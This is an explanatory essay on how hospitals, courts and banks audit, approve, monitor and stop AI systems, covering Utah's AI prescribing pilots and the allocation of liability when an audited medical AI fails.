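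The organisation that will use an AI system should decide whether to deploy it, because it knows the setting and can change how staff use the product. Developers and regulators have to assess a product for many buyers at once, and are unlikely to know whether the doctors at a particular hospital start treatment before a radiologist has seen the image. Liu and colleagues also hold institutions accountable for bringing an AI system into patient care.

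### Dividing the work between developers and hospitals

Liu and colleagues want both developers and users to analyse errors, test subgroups and share the final report. They assign the other tasks according to what each party knows and can change.

| Stage of the audit | Developer | Hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Scoping | Defines the intended use | Checks that this use fits its own task, and defines the impact it wants |
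| Mapping | Lists the system's known risks, including those from the training data | Lists the risks of the clinical task, and what happens before and after the system runs |
| Collecting material | Describes the training and test data | Describes the local data |
| Testing | Alters inputs to provoke errors | Does the same if its access allows |
| Acting on the results | Retrains the model, or changes the cut-off or the intended use | Adds human checks, restricts the system or withdraws it |

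The hospital can't do its share of the audit without the developer's help. Developers should let customers submit their own cases and should also check the system regularly. Liu and colleagues compare these checks with the service plans that come with medical scanners. Hospitals should report the errors they find, including those that staff caught in time, because another hospital may lack the safeguard that caught them.

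In 2022, Liu and colleagues left open who inside a hospital should do the audit, because medical schools don't teach the necessary clinical and computing skills together. They pointed to a proposal from the Royal Australian and New Zealand College of Radiologists, whose *Standards of Practice for Clinical Radiology* (2020) told every radiology practice to name one radiologist to oversee the selection, introduction and monitoring of AI. The job needn't be full-time, and a small practice can give it to an existing radiologist.

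The named radiologist has direct access to senior management, reviews each software update before the practice installs it, and reports harm to the regulator and the manufacturer. The practice has to audit a system soon after introducing it, within six months even for low-risk uses, and at regular intervals afterwards. These audits use a set of "benchmark cases" with known answers. The practice records which version of the software it used for each patient, so it can trace affected patients if a version turns out to be faulty.

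Staff are less likely to assume that somebody else has checked the system when one named person is in charge. But RANZCR expects this person to understand information security, data management and risk management as well as radiology, which is a lot to expect of someone in a part-time role. Liu and colleagues note that clinicians with the right training are rare. RANZCR also requires the medical team to be able to explain how the algorithm reached a conclusion, which may be impossible with deep learning.

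The auditor's lack of independence is a bigger problem. The same radiologist helps to choose a product, introduces it and monitors it, so may be reluctant to report that it was a bad choice. The college requires procedures to keep auditors impartial but leaves each practice to devise them. Banks have more experience of separating these jobs.

### How banks check their models

Banks use models to approve loans, value investments and estimate losses. In 2011, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* to set out how banks should control the risks of these models. Its guiding principle was "effective challenge", which means critical analysis by people who can find a model's weaknesses and get them fixed.

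Effective challenge depends on the incentives, competence and influence of the people who validate the model. They should generally not be the model's developers or users, and should gain nothing from its approval. A bank can base their pay on the quality of their reviews. They need technical skill and good knowledge of the business. They also need explicit authority to question developers and users, and a manager senior enough to make sure someone acts on their findings.

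The regulators didn't think users could replace independent validators, because users are less likely to question a result that benefits them. The same could be true in a radiology department. If a faulty system clears too many scans as normal, the staff have less work and little reason to complain.

Under the 2011 guidance, a bank that found serious deficiencies in a model was to keep it out of use or restrict it tightly until they were fixed, and to reject it if they couldn't be. Risk-control staff could restrict models and allow temporary exceptions to the usual validation, subject to safeguards such as a deadline for completing it. Internal auditors checked that the validators were doing their job, but didn't repeat the validation.

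Each bank was also expected to keep an inventory of its models, including those in development or recently retired. Each entry listed the model's purpose, inputs and restrictions, the people responsible for it, the dates of past and planned validations, and how long the bank expected the model to remain valid. A hospital with such an inventory could find out in minutes which of its systems would be affected if the laboratory changed the units of a blood test.

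In April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced this guidance. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) keeps effective challenge, describes inventories as common practice, and still treats the validation of purchased models as important. It is otherwise less demanding. The regulators expect it to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. They dropped the yearly review of every model and now let banks decide how often to validate. Banks should generally validate a model before first using it, but an urgent business need can justify earlier use under closer control.

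The new guidance isn't enforceable. Regulators won't criticise a bank just for not following it, though they can still act if poor control of models leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. The guidance also excludes generative AI and AI agents, which the regulators call "novel and rapidly evolving". It leaves banks to work out suitable controls for these, so hospitals can't use it as a template for overseeing chatbots.

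### What hospitals and courts can borrow from banks

A large hospital could copy the inventory and the separation of roles without much difficulty. Its statisticians could validate a product that the radiology department wants to buy and have the power to block it. A court system could authorize its research office to validate risk scores and withdraw bad ones, while judges continued to decide individual cases. Both could also follow the 2011 advice to banks on purchased models. Under that advice, if a vendor keeps its code secret, the bank should rely more on comparing the model with others and on testing how its outputs change with its inputs. The bank should also plan for the vendor going out of business.

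Banks and hospitals have different incentives, however. A bank loses money when its model approves people who don't repay, so it has a reason to look for that mistake. When a hospital's system misses a fracture, most of the harm falls on the patient. The 2026 guidance defines model risk as the potential for adverse financial consequences, and a bank may judge a model's importance partly by the size of the portfolio it affects. By that standard, a model that wrongly refused loans to a few hundred creditworthy people might seem unimportant. Hospitals and courts need to rank their systems by how much harm each could do to the people affected.

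For the same reason, hospitals shouldn't copy the exemption for small institutions. A small bank's failure usually damages the economy less than a large bank's, but a missed fracture is just as serious in a small hospital as in a large one.

Banks also find it easier to learn from results, because they can see whether borrowers repay. A radiologist may never hear about a missed tumour if the patient goes to another hospital, and a court can't observe what a jailed defendant would have done if released. Similarly, banks can't observe whether the applicants they turned down would have repaid.

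### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act legally requires some of this division of labour for systems it classifies as high-risk. These include many medical devices that use AI, software that assesses people's creditworthiness, and systems that help judges research and apply the law. Three of the Act's articles matter most to people who use these systems.

Article 13 requires developers to give deployers instructions for use that state the system's intended purpose, the accuracy the developer measured, and the foreseeable circumstances in which the system could endanger health, safety or fundamental rights. Where appropriate, the instructions must also describe the training data and give the system's performance for particular groups of people. They must explain how to interpret the output, oversee the system, maintain it and keep its logs.

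Article 14 requires developers to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. They must be able to understand its capabilities and limits, notice when it behaves unexpectedly and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to disregard or reverse an output and to stop the system safely. The design should also help them stay aware of automation bias, which the article specifically mentions.

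Article 26 sets out the deployer's duties. The hospital, court or bank has to:

- follow the instructions for use
- assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support
- make sure that any input data it controls is relevant and sufficiently representative for the intended purpose
- monitor the system, and suspend it and inform the developer and the authorities if it may present a serious risk
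- report serious incidents
- keep the logs under its control for at least six months, unless other law sets a different period

An amendment in 2026 postponed these duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act, such as credit scoring and the work of courts. For AI in regulated products such as medical devices, it postponed them from August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

Even then, Article 26 won't explicitly require a hospital to test a system on its own patients before using it. A hospital could follow the instructions, train its staff and monitor the results, and still discover only after launch that the detector works badly on its portable X-ray machines. Awareness of automation bias is also a weak safeguard, since doctors with 20 hours of AI training still followed bad advice. Article 13 will probably help auditors most, because it will oblige developers to supply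 much of what an auditor needs to read. A hospital outside Europe could ask for the same information in its contract, and a developer that already sells in Europe would find it hard to claim that it doesn't exist.

### Outside assurance and small hospitals

No equivalent law applies to American hospitals, but several private schemes offer help. In a 2024 article in *JAMA*, Nigam Shah and colleagues proposed a network of laboratories that would test health-care AI on data from many hospitals. The Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), whose members include hospitals and technology companies, planned to certify such laboratories. Some Republican members of Congress objected that large companies and hospitals could judge products that competed with their own.

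Another approach is to assess the hospital. In September 2025 CHAI and the Joint Commission, which accredits most American hospitals, published voluntary guidance on using AI responsibly. It covers governance, privacy, data security, checks for risk and bias, monitoring, staff training and the reporting of safety events. The two organisations planned to follow it with a voluntary certification. URAC, another accreditation body, launched a programme in 2025 with separate standards for developers and users.

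A certificate of this kind would show that a hospital has a sound process for assessing AI, but not that any particular product works there. A laboratory's report can show that a product performs well on the laboratory's cases, but the product may still not suit a rural hospital with older scanners and no radiologist on duty at night.

Small hospitals have the most to gain from shared tests. Suppose a thorough outside evaluation costs $60,000. Few small hospitals would pay that for a single product, but 20 could commission it together for $3,000 each. The auditor would also be more independent than one chosen and paid by the developer, and the hospitals could require it to publish bad results as well as good ones. Each hospital would then need only a short local check for gross failures.

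A hospital can't delegate everything, though. The Federal Reserve and OCC advised banks that hire outside validators to agree on the scope of the work in writing, and to name an employee who can understand the results and make sure someone deals with any problems. In a small hospital, this person could be the radiologist RANZCR's standards call for, and several hospitals could share one. A hospital with nobody to fill this role should avoid systems whose mistakes could seriously hurt someone.

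### Approve, restrict, pilot or reject

When the results are in, the deploying organisation has four options:

- It can approve the system for the intended use, if the system has met the requirements set before testing.
- It can restrict the system to the cases on which it did well. For example, staff might use a fracture detector only for adults without metal implants.
- It can run a pilot, if one important question remains that only supervised use can answer, such as whether doctors still find the fractures that the detector misses.
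- It can reject the system, because the system makes too many errors or because the developer won't provide essential information.

A pilot can become a way to avoid rejecting a system. The pilot needs a fixed end date, and the system should go out of use on that date unless the committee has actively approved it.

A committee should decide whether to deploy the system. Its members should between them know the clinical or legal work, the statistics and the computer systems, and ideally they include someone who can speak for patients or defendants. The person who led the tests should be able to block approval, and only the organisation's top management should be able to overrule them, in writing. Otherwise a department that has already promised its staff a new tool can treat bad audit results as mere advice.

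The written decision should include the system's version and settings, the cases in which it may be used, and the date approval expires. It should also name an owner responsible for how staff use the system and a different person to monitor the results.

### Stop thresholds and new audits

Whoever approves the system should also specify when the organisation will stop using it. Liu and colleagues recommend "hard stop thresholds", minimum levels of performance that everyone involved agrees on in advance. If the system falls below one, the hospital takes it out of use immediately. Agreeing on a threshold is much easier before launch, because once a department relies on a system, its staff will be tempted to explain each bad month as a fluke.

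The threshold for stopping a system has to allow for chance. Suppose a fracture detector has a sensitivity of 90%, and each month the hospital checks its results on 50 confirmed fractures. On average, the detector will miss five. If the hospital stops it after ten or more misses in a month, a detector that is still working normally has only about a 2% chance of being stopped that month. If the sensitivity has dropped to 75%, the hospital has about an 84% chance of noticing the drop in the first month. With a stricter limit of seven misses, a normal detector would have a 23% chance of being stopped in any given month.

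Even with a limit of ten, the hospital has about a 26% chance of stopping a detector that is working normally at least once in a year. It may accept this if it can manage without the system for a week while someone investigates. A single case of an outcome that must never happen should be enough to stop the system.

Stopping suddenly can also cause harm, particularly if the hospital has cut staff or changed its working hours because of the system. Liu and colleagues advise weighing this harm against the harm of continuing. RANZCR requires practices to have arrangements to keep services running if an AI tool becomes unavailable. Hospitals should make these arrangements before launch, because a hospital that can't function without a system will find it very hard to enforce a stop threshold.

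Less serious events, such as a new software version, new scanners or use on a new group of patients, should trigger a new audit without stopping the system. Expert overrides should also trigger one if they are frequent or consistently improve the results, since the 2011 bank guidance treats either as a sign that the model probably needs revision. The new audit can concentrate on what changed, but the organisation should repeat the full audit from time to time because small changes add up.

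### Utah's acne pilot

Utah recently decided to deploy a medical AI in stages. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can adjust how an existing rule applies to one AI product for a limited, supervised period, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions*. In October 2026 the state began a one-year pilot with a company called Nolla Health (Sunil, 2026, *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor*). Nolla's AI assesses a patient's acne and can issue a first prescription without a doctor's visit, but only from a short list of topical treatments.

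*Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) describes a pilot in which physicians supervise the AI system less closely as the number of patients grows. A physician approves every prescription in advance for the first 100 patients and reviews prescriptions afterwards for patients 101 to 500. From then on, a physician checks a sample every week.

These numbers are large enough to reveal common faults but not rare ones. The table gives the chance that at least one of the first 100 or 500 patients would suffer a particular harm, and how many patients the pilot would need for a 95% chance of seeing that harm at least once.

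| True rate of the harm | Chance of at least one case in 100 patients | Chance of at least one case in 500 patients | Patients needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 63% | 99% | About 300 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10% | 39% | About 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 5% | About 30,000 |

If 500 patients use the system without serious harm, the true rate of serious harm could still be as high as about 1 in 170. Even if the physician checked 20 prescriptions a week for a year, the sample would have only about a 65% chance of including an error that affects one prescription in 1,000.

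These figures also assume that the reviewer recognises every harm. A physician who reads the prescription and the patient's answers can see whether the treatment was reasonable, but not whether the patient later had a severe skin reaction or forgot to mention a pregnancy. Someone has to contact patients some weeks later to find out.

An absence of harm in the first stage is also weak evidence that the AI would be safe without physicians, since they may have corrected its mistakes before patients received the treatment. The useful figure from this stage is how often physicians changed the AI's choice. To keep that figure unbiased, physicians should choose a treatment before seeing the AI's suggestion.

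Rare dangers are easier to study with invented patients. Some acne creams, for example, are unsuitable during pregnancy, but only a handful of 500 real patients might be pregnant. So testers could write 300 cases in which a patient mentions a pregnancy in different ways, some indirect. If the system handled all 300 correctly, its failure rate on cases like these would probably be below 1%.

The small numbers are easier to defend for acne than for most of medicine, since creams rarely cause lasting harm and patients can stop using them. Utah's earlier pilot, with the company Doctronic, lets an AI renew prescriptions for a much wider range of drugs. Stanford University's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* reports that physicians would review the first 250 patients in real time and the next 1,000 afterwards. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside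 Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, the programme covers 191 drugs, including psychiatric medicines. If the 1,250 patients were spread evenly, physicians would review fewer than seven per drug.

A better plan would tie each stage to results as well as to the number of prescriptions. The state could require, for example, that physicians change no more than 2 of the first 100 prescriptions and that follow-up calls reveal no serious harm. Meeting that standard would still be only modest evidence, because a system that needs correcting 6% of the time could pass by luck. The plan should also specify what would send the system back to an earlier stage.

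Utah's officials and doctors have disagreed about who should make such decisions. In April 2026 the state's medical licensing board called for the immediate suspension of the Doctronic pilot. According to the law firm Hooper Lundy, the board argued that it was best placed to judge whether a refill met the standard of care. The state's AI office refused, saying the system was "operating safely at the standard of care". The Utah Department of Commerce (2026), which includes the office, replied that a physician was still reviewing every refill and that the department had no interest in any company's finances.

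Both bodies have incentives that could bias them. The AI office is officially meant to foster innovation as well as protect the public, and doctors may be wary of a product that could replace some of their work. But the licensing board has the medical knowledge needed for the decision. Utah could let the AI office run the pilots and give the licensing board the power to stop them on safety grounds, much as a bank lets one group use a model and another restrict its use.

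## Who answers for the harm when an audited system fails?

Even a careful audit misses some faults. A patient harmed by such a fault may sue the doctor, the hospital or the developer. The rules that decide who pays also affect who has a financial reason to audit the system beforehand. Courts have decided few such cases, so much of the debate is about proposals and experiments.

### Negligence and product liability

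Negligence is a failure to take reasonable care. According to *Controversies in the Application of AI in Radiology*, a review from Romania, a patient who sues a radiologist has to show harm, fault, and a clear causal link between them. A professional is at fault if their work falls below the standard of care, which is roughly what a competent colleague would have done in the same situation.

Under product liability law, even a careful manufacturer may have to pay for harm from a defective product. In the United States, a product can be defective because a particular unit was badly made, the design was unreasonably dangerous, or the warnings were inadequate. Copies of a program are normally identical, so disputes about AI usually concern the design or the warnings.

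American courts don't always treat software as a product. In 2020 a federal appeals court rejected a claim over the risk score that New Jersey judges used in bail decisions, holding that the score wasn't a product under state law. The plaintiff's son had been killed, allegedly by a man released after the score was introduced. Federal law also blocks many claims over medical devices that passed the FDA's strictest review. It usually doesn't block claims over devices cleared as "substantially equivalent" to older ones, and most medical AI is cleared this way.

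### Where opacity strains the rules

A single error doesn't prove a defect. A detector with 90% sensitivity misses one brain bleed in ten even when it works as advertised. The patient's lawyer would have to show that the miss was a type of failure that a better design or warning would have prevented. That requires the kind of subgroup test an auditor runs, and an injured patient doesn't have the cases or the system access to run one.

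Cause is also hard to prove. *Governing Artificial Intelligence in Radiology* notes that opacity makes it difficult to say whether an error came from the doctor's reliance on the system or from the developer's poor testing. In an American civil case, the patient usually has to show that the fault more likely than not caused the harm. Suppose an AI system failed to mark a cancer and the radiologist then missed it. In Taib's small eye-tracking experiment, readers found 71% of such cancers without AI and 39% with it. So of every 100 such cancers, they missed 61 with AI and would have found at least 32 of those without it. That is at least 52%, which would barely meet the patient's burden of proof on this point.

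The standard of care is unsettled because doctors have no agreed practice for following or overruling AI. A 2025 brief in *JAMA Health Forum*, summarised in Medical Economics' *Are physicians at fault for AI errors?*, describes a "no-win" position in which doctors are expected to rely on opaque tools but are still held fully accountable.

American judges sometimes decide whether a precaution was required with a formula from a 1947 case about a runaway barge. Leaving out the precaution is negligent if

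B < P × L

where B is the cost of the precaution, P the probability of harm without it and L the size of the loss. If a $30,000 local test would prevent a 5% yearly chance of a $2 million injury, the expected loss is $100,000 and a hospital that skipped the test looks careless. The difficulty is that the hospital may not know P until it has done the test.

Doctors may not have long to wait for a settled standard. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* cites Leonard Berlin's study of lawsuits in Cook County, Illinois. The first suit involving ultrasound came more than ten years after the technology was introduced. The gap was eight years for CT and four years for MRI.

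### How mock jurors treat a doctor who disagrees with AI

Michael Bernstein and colleagues tested how AI affects jurors' verdicts in a 2025 study in *NEJM AI*. More than 1,300 members of the public read about a radiologist who was being sued for missing either a brain bleed or an abnormality in the chest. The researchers varied what participants learned about the AI. When the AI had flagged what the radiologist missed, 72.9% sided with the plaintiff in the brain case and 78.7% in the chest case. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) gives the comparisons for the brain bleed:

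| What the participants read | Share who sided with the plaintiff |
|---|---|
| No mention of AI | 56% |
| The AI missed the bleed too | 50% |
| The AI missed it too, and participants learned its false omission rate | About 33% |
| The AI found the bleed | 72.9% |

The false omission rate is the share of the system's negative results that are wrong. The difference between 56% and 50% could be due to chance, so an AI system that makes the same mistake as the radiologist may not protect them unless jurors also hear how often it errs. Bernstein thinks people tend to assume that AI is always right, and have more sympathy for a radiologist who contradicts it once they know it makes mistakes. In *Docs' AI risk*, Bettelheim and Owens (2026) write that the same assumption puts doctors who disagree with an algorithm in a difficult position.

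Berlin observed that once someone points out an abnormality on an X-ray, jurors can see it for themselves and find it hard to excuse a trained radiologist who didn't. AI may add to this problem, because a box the software drew at the time of the scan makes the abnormality just as obvious and also proves that the radiologist had a warning.

In a follow-up, *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, 282 participants read about a missed brain bleed. Nearly 75% found that the radiologist had failed in their duty of care when the radiologist reviewed the scan once, compared with 53% when the radiologist reviewed it twice, though the conclusion was the same and wrong each time. Brian Sheppard, a law professor and co-author, told Radiology Business that hospitals could use such results to decide which workflow to require. A hospital that did so might choose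 a workflow because it impresses jurors, even if another would catch more bleeds.

The pattern extends beyond missed abnormalities to treatment decisions. In 2020, Kevin Tobia and colleagues recruited 2,000 Americans for *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*. Participants read about a doctor who accepted or rejected an AI system's recommended dose of chemotherapy. When the AI recommended the standard dose, accepting it reduced the doctor's risk of liability. When it recommended an unusual dose, rejecting the advice gave no similar protection, even though the doctor had provided standard care.

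Bettelheim (2026), in *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy*, reasonably presents the mock-jury research as a warning to doctors. But the participants read short written cases alone, while real jurors hear expert witnesses and argue with each other before they decide. In some countries, court-appointed experts determine liability instead of jurors. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, extended the research to such systems with a randomised trial.

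### Should the doctor be ultimately responsible?

The Federation of State Medical Boards (FSMB) represents the bodies that license and discipline American doctors. In 2024 it said that the physician is ultimately responsible for using AI and should answer for any harm that results. State boards can suspend a licence but don't award damages, so this position mainly concerns professional discipline, though the same principle could guide a malpractice court.

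There are good reasons to hold the doctor responsible. The doctor is often the only party who has examined the patient, and a patient can identify the doctor more easily than a fault in a supply chain. A doctor who expected someone else to pay might also check less carefully. Some doctors accept the principle. At an AMA panel covered by Medical Economics, a speaker said that physicians who use AI "are ultimately responsible for patient outcomes", but also wanted the law to require developers to disclose what their tools can and can't do.

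The AMA took a different position in a framework published on 29 October 2026, which gives physicians, developers and health-care organisations distinct responsibilities. According to Vaidya (2026), in *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI*, the AMA's main reason is that doctors don't control many aspects of how a system is developed and deployed, so they shouldn't be expected to protect patients from it.

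In November the AMA called for state and federal laws to put this into effect, as Bettelheim (2026), in *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes*, reports. It wants:

- protection for physicians when an AI product injures a patient although they used it as intended
- liability for hospitals, insurers and vendors that require doctors to use a particular product, if the product then makes a harmful error
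- a duty on AI companies to carry adequate liability insurance and to disclose their products' limitations and performance

In one example from the AMA, a system makes a plausible recommendation from incomplete laboratory results or an outdated diagnosis, and the doctor may have no way to check it. Legal and medical experts raise a similar case, in which triage software underestimates how ill a patient is and the doctor never finds out. Holding the doctor responsible in either case would do little to prevent further errors.

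The AMA represents the physicians its proposal would protect, and it has sought this outcome for some time. In its comments on the White House's AI plan, it supported a policy that "limits physician liability for AI errors". Other groups also favour rules that suit them. Hospitals generally want developers and vendors to be responsible for monitoring performance, because flaws in opaque systems are hard to detect. AdvaMed, which represents device makers, opposes new monitoring duties that aren't based on a product's actual risk.

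The weakest part of the AMA's plan is the phrase "as intended". A radiologist who reads every scan but accepts the software's answer without much thought is arguably using it as intended. If the law protected that radiologist, it would remove one reason to look properly. A narrower rule would protect doctors from liability only when a competent colleague with the same information and time could not have caught the error. The plan could also leave patients worse off if they could no longer sue an insured doctor and instead had to prove that a software company's product was defective. Mandatory insurance would ensure that the company could pay, but wouldn't make the defect easier to prove.

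### Contracts that move the risk

The hospital and developer may already have agreed who pays. A software licence can include several terms that matter after an accident:

- A disclaimer states that the software only advises and that the clinician makes every decision.
- A liability cap limits what the developer owes the hospital, often to the fees for one year.
- An indemnity clause obliges one party to cover the other's losses if a third party, such as a patient, sues.

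If a hospital pays $50,000 a year for a detector and has to pay a patient $2 million, a cap on the developer's liability at one year's fees would leave the hospital with at least $1.95 million of the loss. If the hospital had also agreed to indemnify the developer, it would have to pay the developer's legal bills and damages as well.

The terms of a software licence can affect a patient's legal case even though the patient never signs it. Bettelheim describes a wrongful death suit in Alabama over a screening tool for heart abnormalities, in which the developer escaped liability because its licence left final medical decisions to doctors. An opinion piece on KevinMD (2026), a website where clinicians write about their work, argues that such terms were tolerable when software scheduled appointments but not when it writes suicide risk assessments. It recommends clear performance claims and "real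 indemnification" by the vendor.

*AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* (Bruce, 2026) reports that the AMA's framework also targets vendors' indemnity clauses. Doctors can face similar terms from their employers. The Texas Medical Association's *Texas Helps Advance National Policy at AMA Interim Meeting* reports that AMA delegates backed a model state law against indemnification in employment contracts. Until such laws exist, a hospital's best chance to change the terms is before it signs. A vendor that advertises 95% sensitivity but won't accept any liability if the true figure is 70% may not be confident in its own number.

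### The European Union's new rules

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, explicitly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, the deadline for member states to change their national laws. Earlier products remain under the 1985 rules.

The injured person still has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but the directive makes each easier to prove for an opaque system. If the claim is plausible, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence while protecting trade secrets. The court must presume a defect if the manufacturer refuses, if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned in normal use. If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult after disclosure, and the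 claimant shows that a defect or causal link is likely, the court presumes it unless the manufacturer disproves it.

Manufacturers can't use a contract to exclude their liability to the injured person. They can usually avoid liability by proving that no one could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. That defence would be hard to make for a failure that a test on 400 ordinary scans would have revealed.

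The directive covers death, injury, and damage to property or data. It wouldn't help a defendant who received a longer sentence because of a faulty risk score, or an applicant wrongly refused a loan. It also doesn't govern negligence claims against doctors and hospitals. The European Commission proposed a separate directive to make fault easier to prove in AI cases, but withdrew it in 2025.

### One missed bleed under four sets of rules

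Suppose a hospital uses a detector for brain bleeds on scans from two machines. The detector misses small bleeds on scans from the older machine, but nobody has tested it separately on those scans. One night the detector misses a patient's bleed, a tired radiologist misses it too, and the patient suffers permanent brain damage. A court sets damages at $2 million.

| Rule | Who pays | Who gains a reason to audit |
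|---|---|---|
| The physician is ultimately responsible | The radiologist's insurer, and often the hospital as employer | The radiologist, who can't test the system, and the hospital if it shares the cost |
| The licence puts the risk on the buyer | The hospital | The hospital |
| Responsibility follows control, as the AMA argues | The developer if it should have found or disclosed the weakness, the hospital if the manual excluded the older machine, and the radiologist if the bleed was obvious | Each party, for the part it controls |
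| The EU directive | The developer if the system was defective, and possibly the hospital or radiologist under national negligence law | Mainly the developer |

If the radiologist has to pay for the harm, the person least able to audit the system has the strongest incentive to prevent failures. The radiologist may read scans more slowly or order more follow-up scans, but is unlikely to discover that the older machine is the problem.

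Dividing responsibility is fairer, but may leave each party with too small a share of the cost to make prevention worthwhile. Suppose the accident would happen about once in 20 years at any hospital with such a machine, costing an average of $100,000 a year, and a $30,000 yearly test would prevent it. A hospital that bore the whole cost would run the test, but one that bore a quarter would save only $25,000 a year and might skip it. If the developer had 50 such customers and bore half the cost, it would lose $2.5 million a year, far more than a study of older machines would cost. The developer should therefore bear most of the liability for faults that recur across hospitals, and each hospital should bear most of it for faults that come from its own equipment or staffing.

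These sums overstate the pressure on everyone, because most injured patients never sue. Researchers who examined 1984 records from New York hospitals found that fewer than 2% of patients injured by negligent care filed a claim. Insurance weakens the incentive further unless insurers charge less to hospitals that audit. American judges are immune from damages for their rulings, so a court system has almost no financial reason to test the risk scores it uses. Liability is therefore too weak to replace a legal duty to audit, though it can support one.

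### Does a written audit protect its author?

A hospital's lawyers may worry that an audit report will help a patient who sues, because each party in an American lawsuit can usually demand relevant documents from the other. Suppose the report shows that the detector missed 6 of 20 bleeds on the older machine, and the hospital used it there anyway. The patient's lawyer no longer has to prove that the hospital could have foreseen the harm. In some states, a jury might also award punitive damages for knowingly ignoring a danger.

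If the hospital had instead restricted the detector to the newer machine, the same report would be good evidence of reasonable care. It would also supply error rates, and in Bernstein's experiment, learning such rates made jurors more lenient toward a radiologist. But a jury judging the hospital might wonder why it bought a system with those error rates, so the report should also explain why the hospital considered them acceptable and what staff would do about the remaining errors.

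Having no report is also risky, because a hospital that never tested the detector can be accused of failing to take an obvious precaution. That accusation will become harder to answer as testing becomes normal practice.

Some American laws keep certain safety records out of lawsuits. State laws often protect doctors' reviews of each other's work, and a 2005 federal law protects material that hospitals prepare for registered patient safety organisations. Whether either kind of law covers an audit done before a purchase depends on the state and on how the hospital organises the work. Federal courts also generally don't allow safety improvements made after an accident to be used as proof of negligence, so that nobody is punished for fixing a fault. This rule doesn't necessarily protect the report that recommended the fix.

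Fear of lawsuits can also affect the records that auditors need. *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, a pilot study with chest X-rays, mentions legal disclosure as a consequence of keeping AI results in a patient's file. A radiologist who has overruled the software has a reason to want its answer deleted. But a hospital that deletes those answers can't measure how often staff overrule the system or check who was right, and an injured patient loses evidence. Lawmakers could bar the use of auditors' written opinions in court while requiring hospitals to keep the outputs, test results and version records and give patients access to them.
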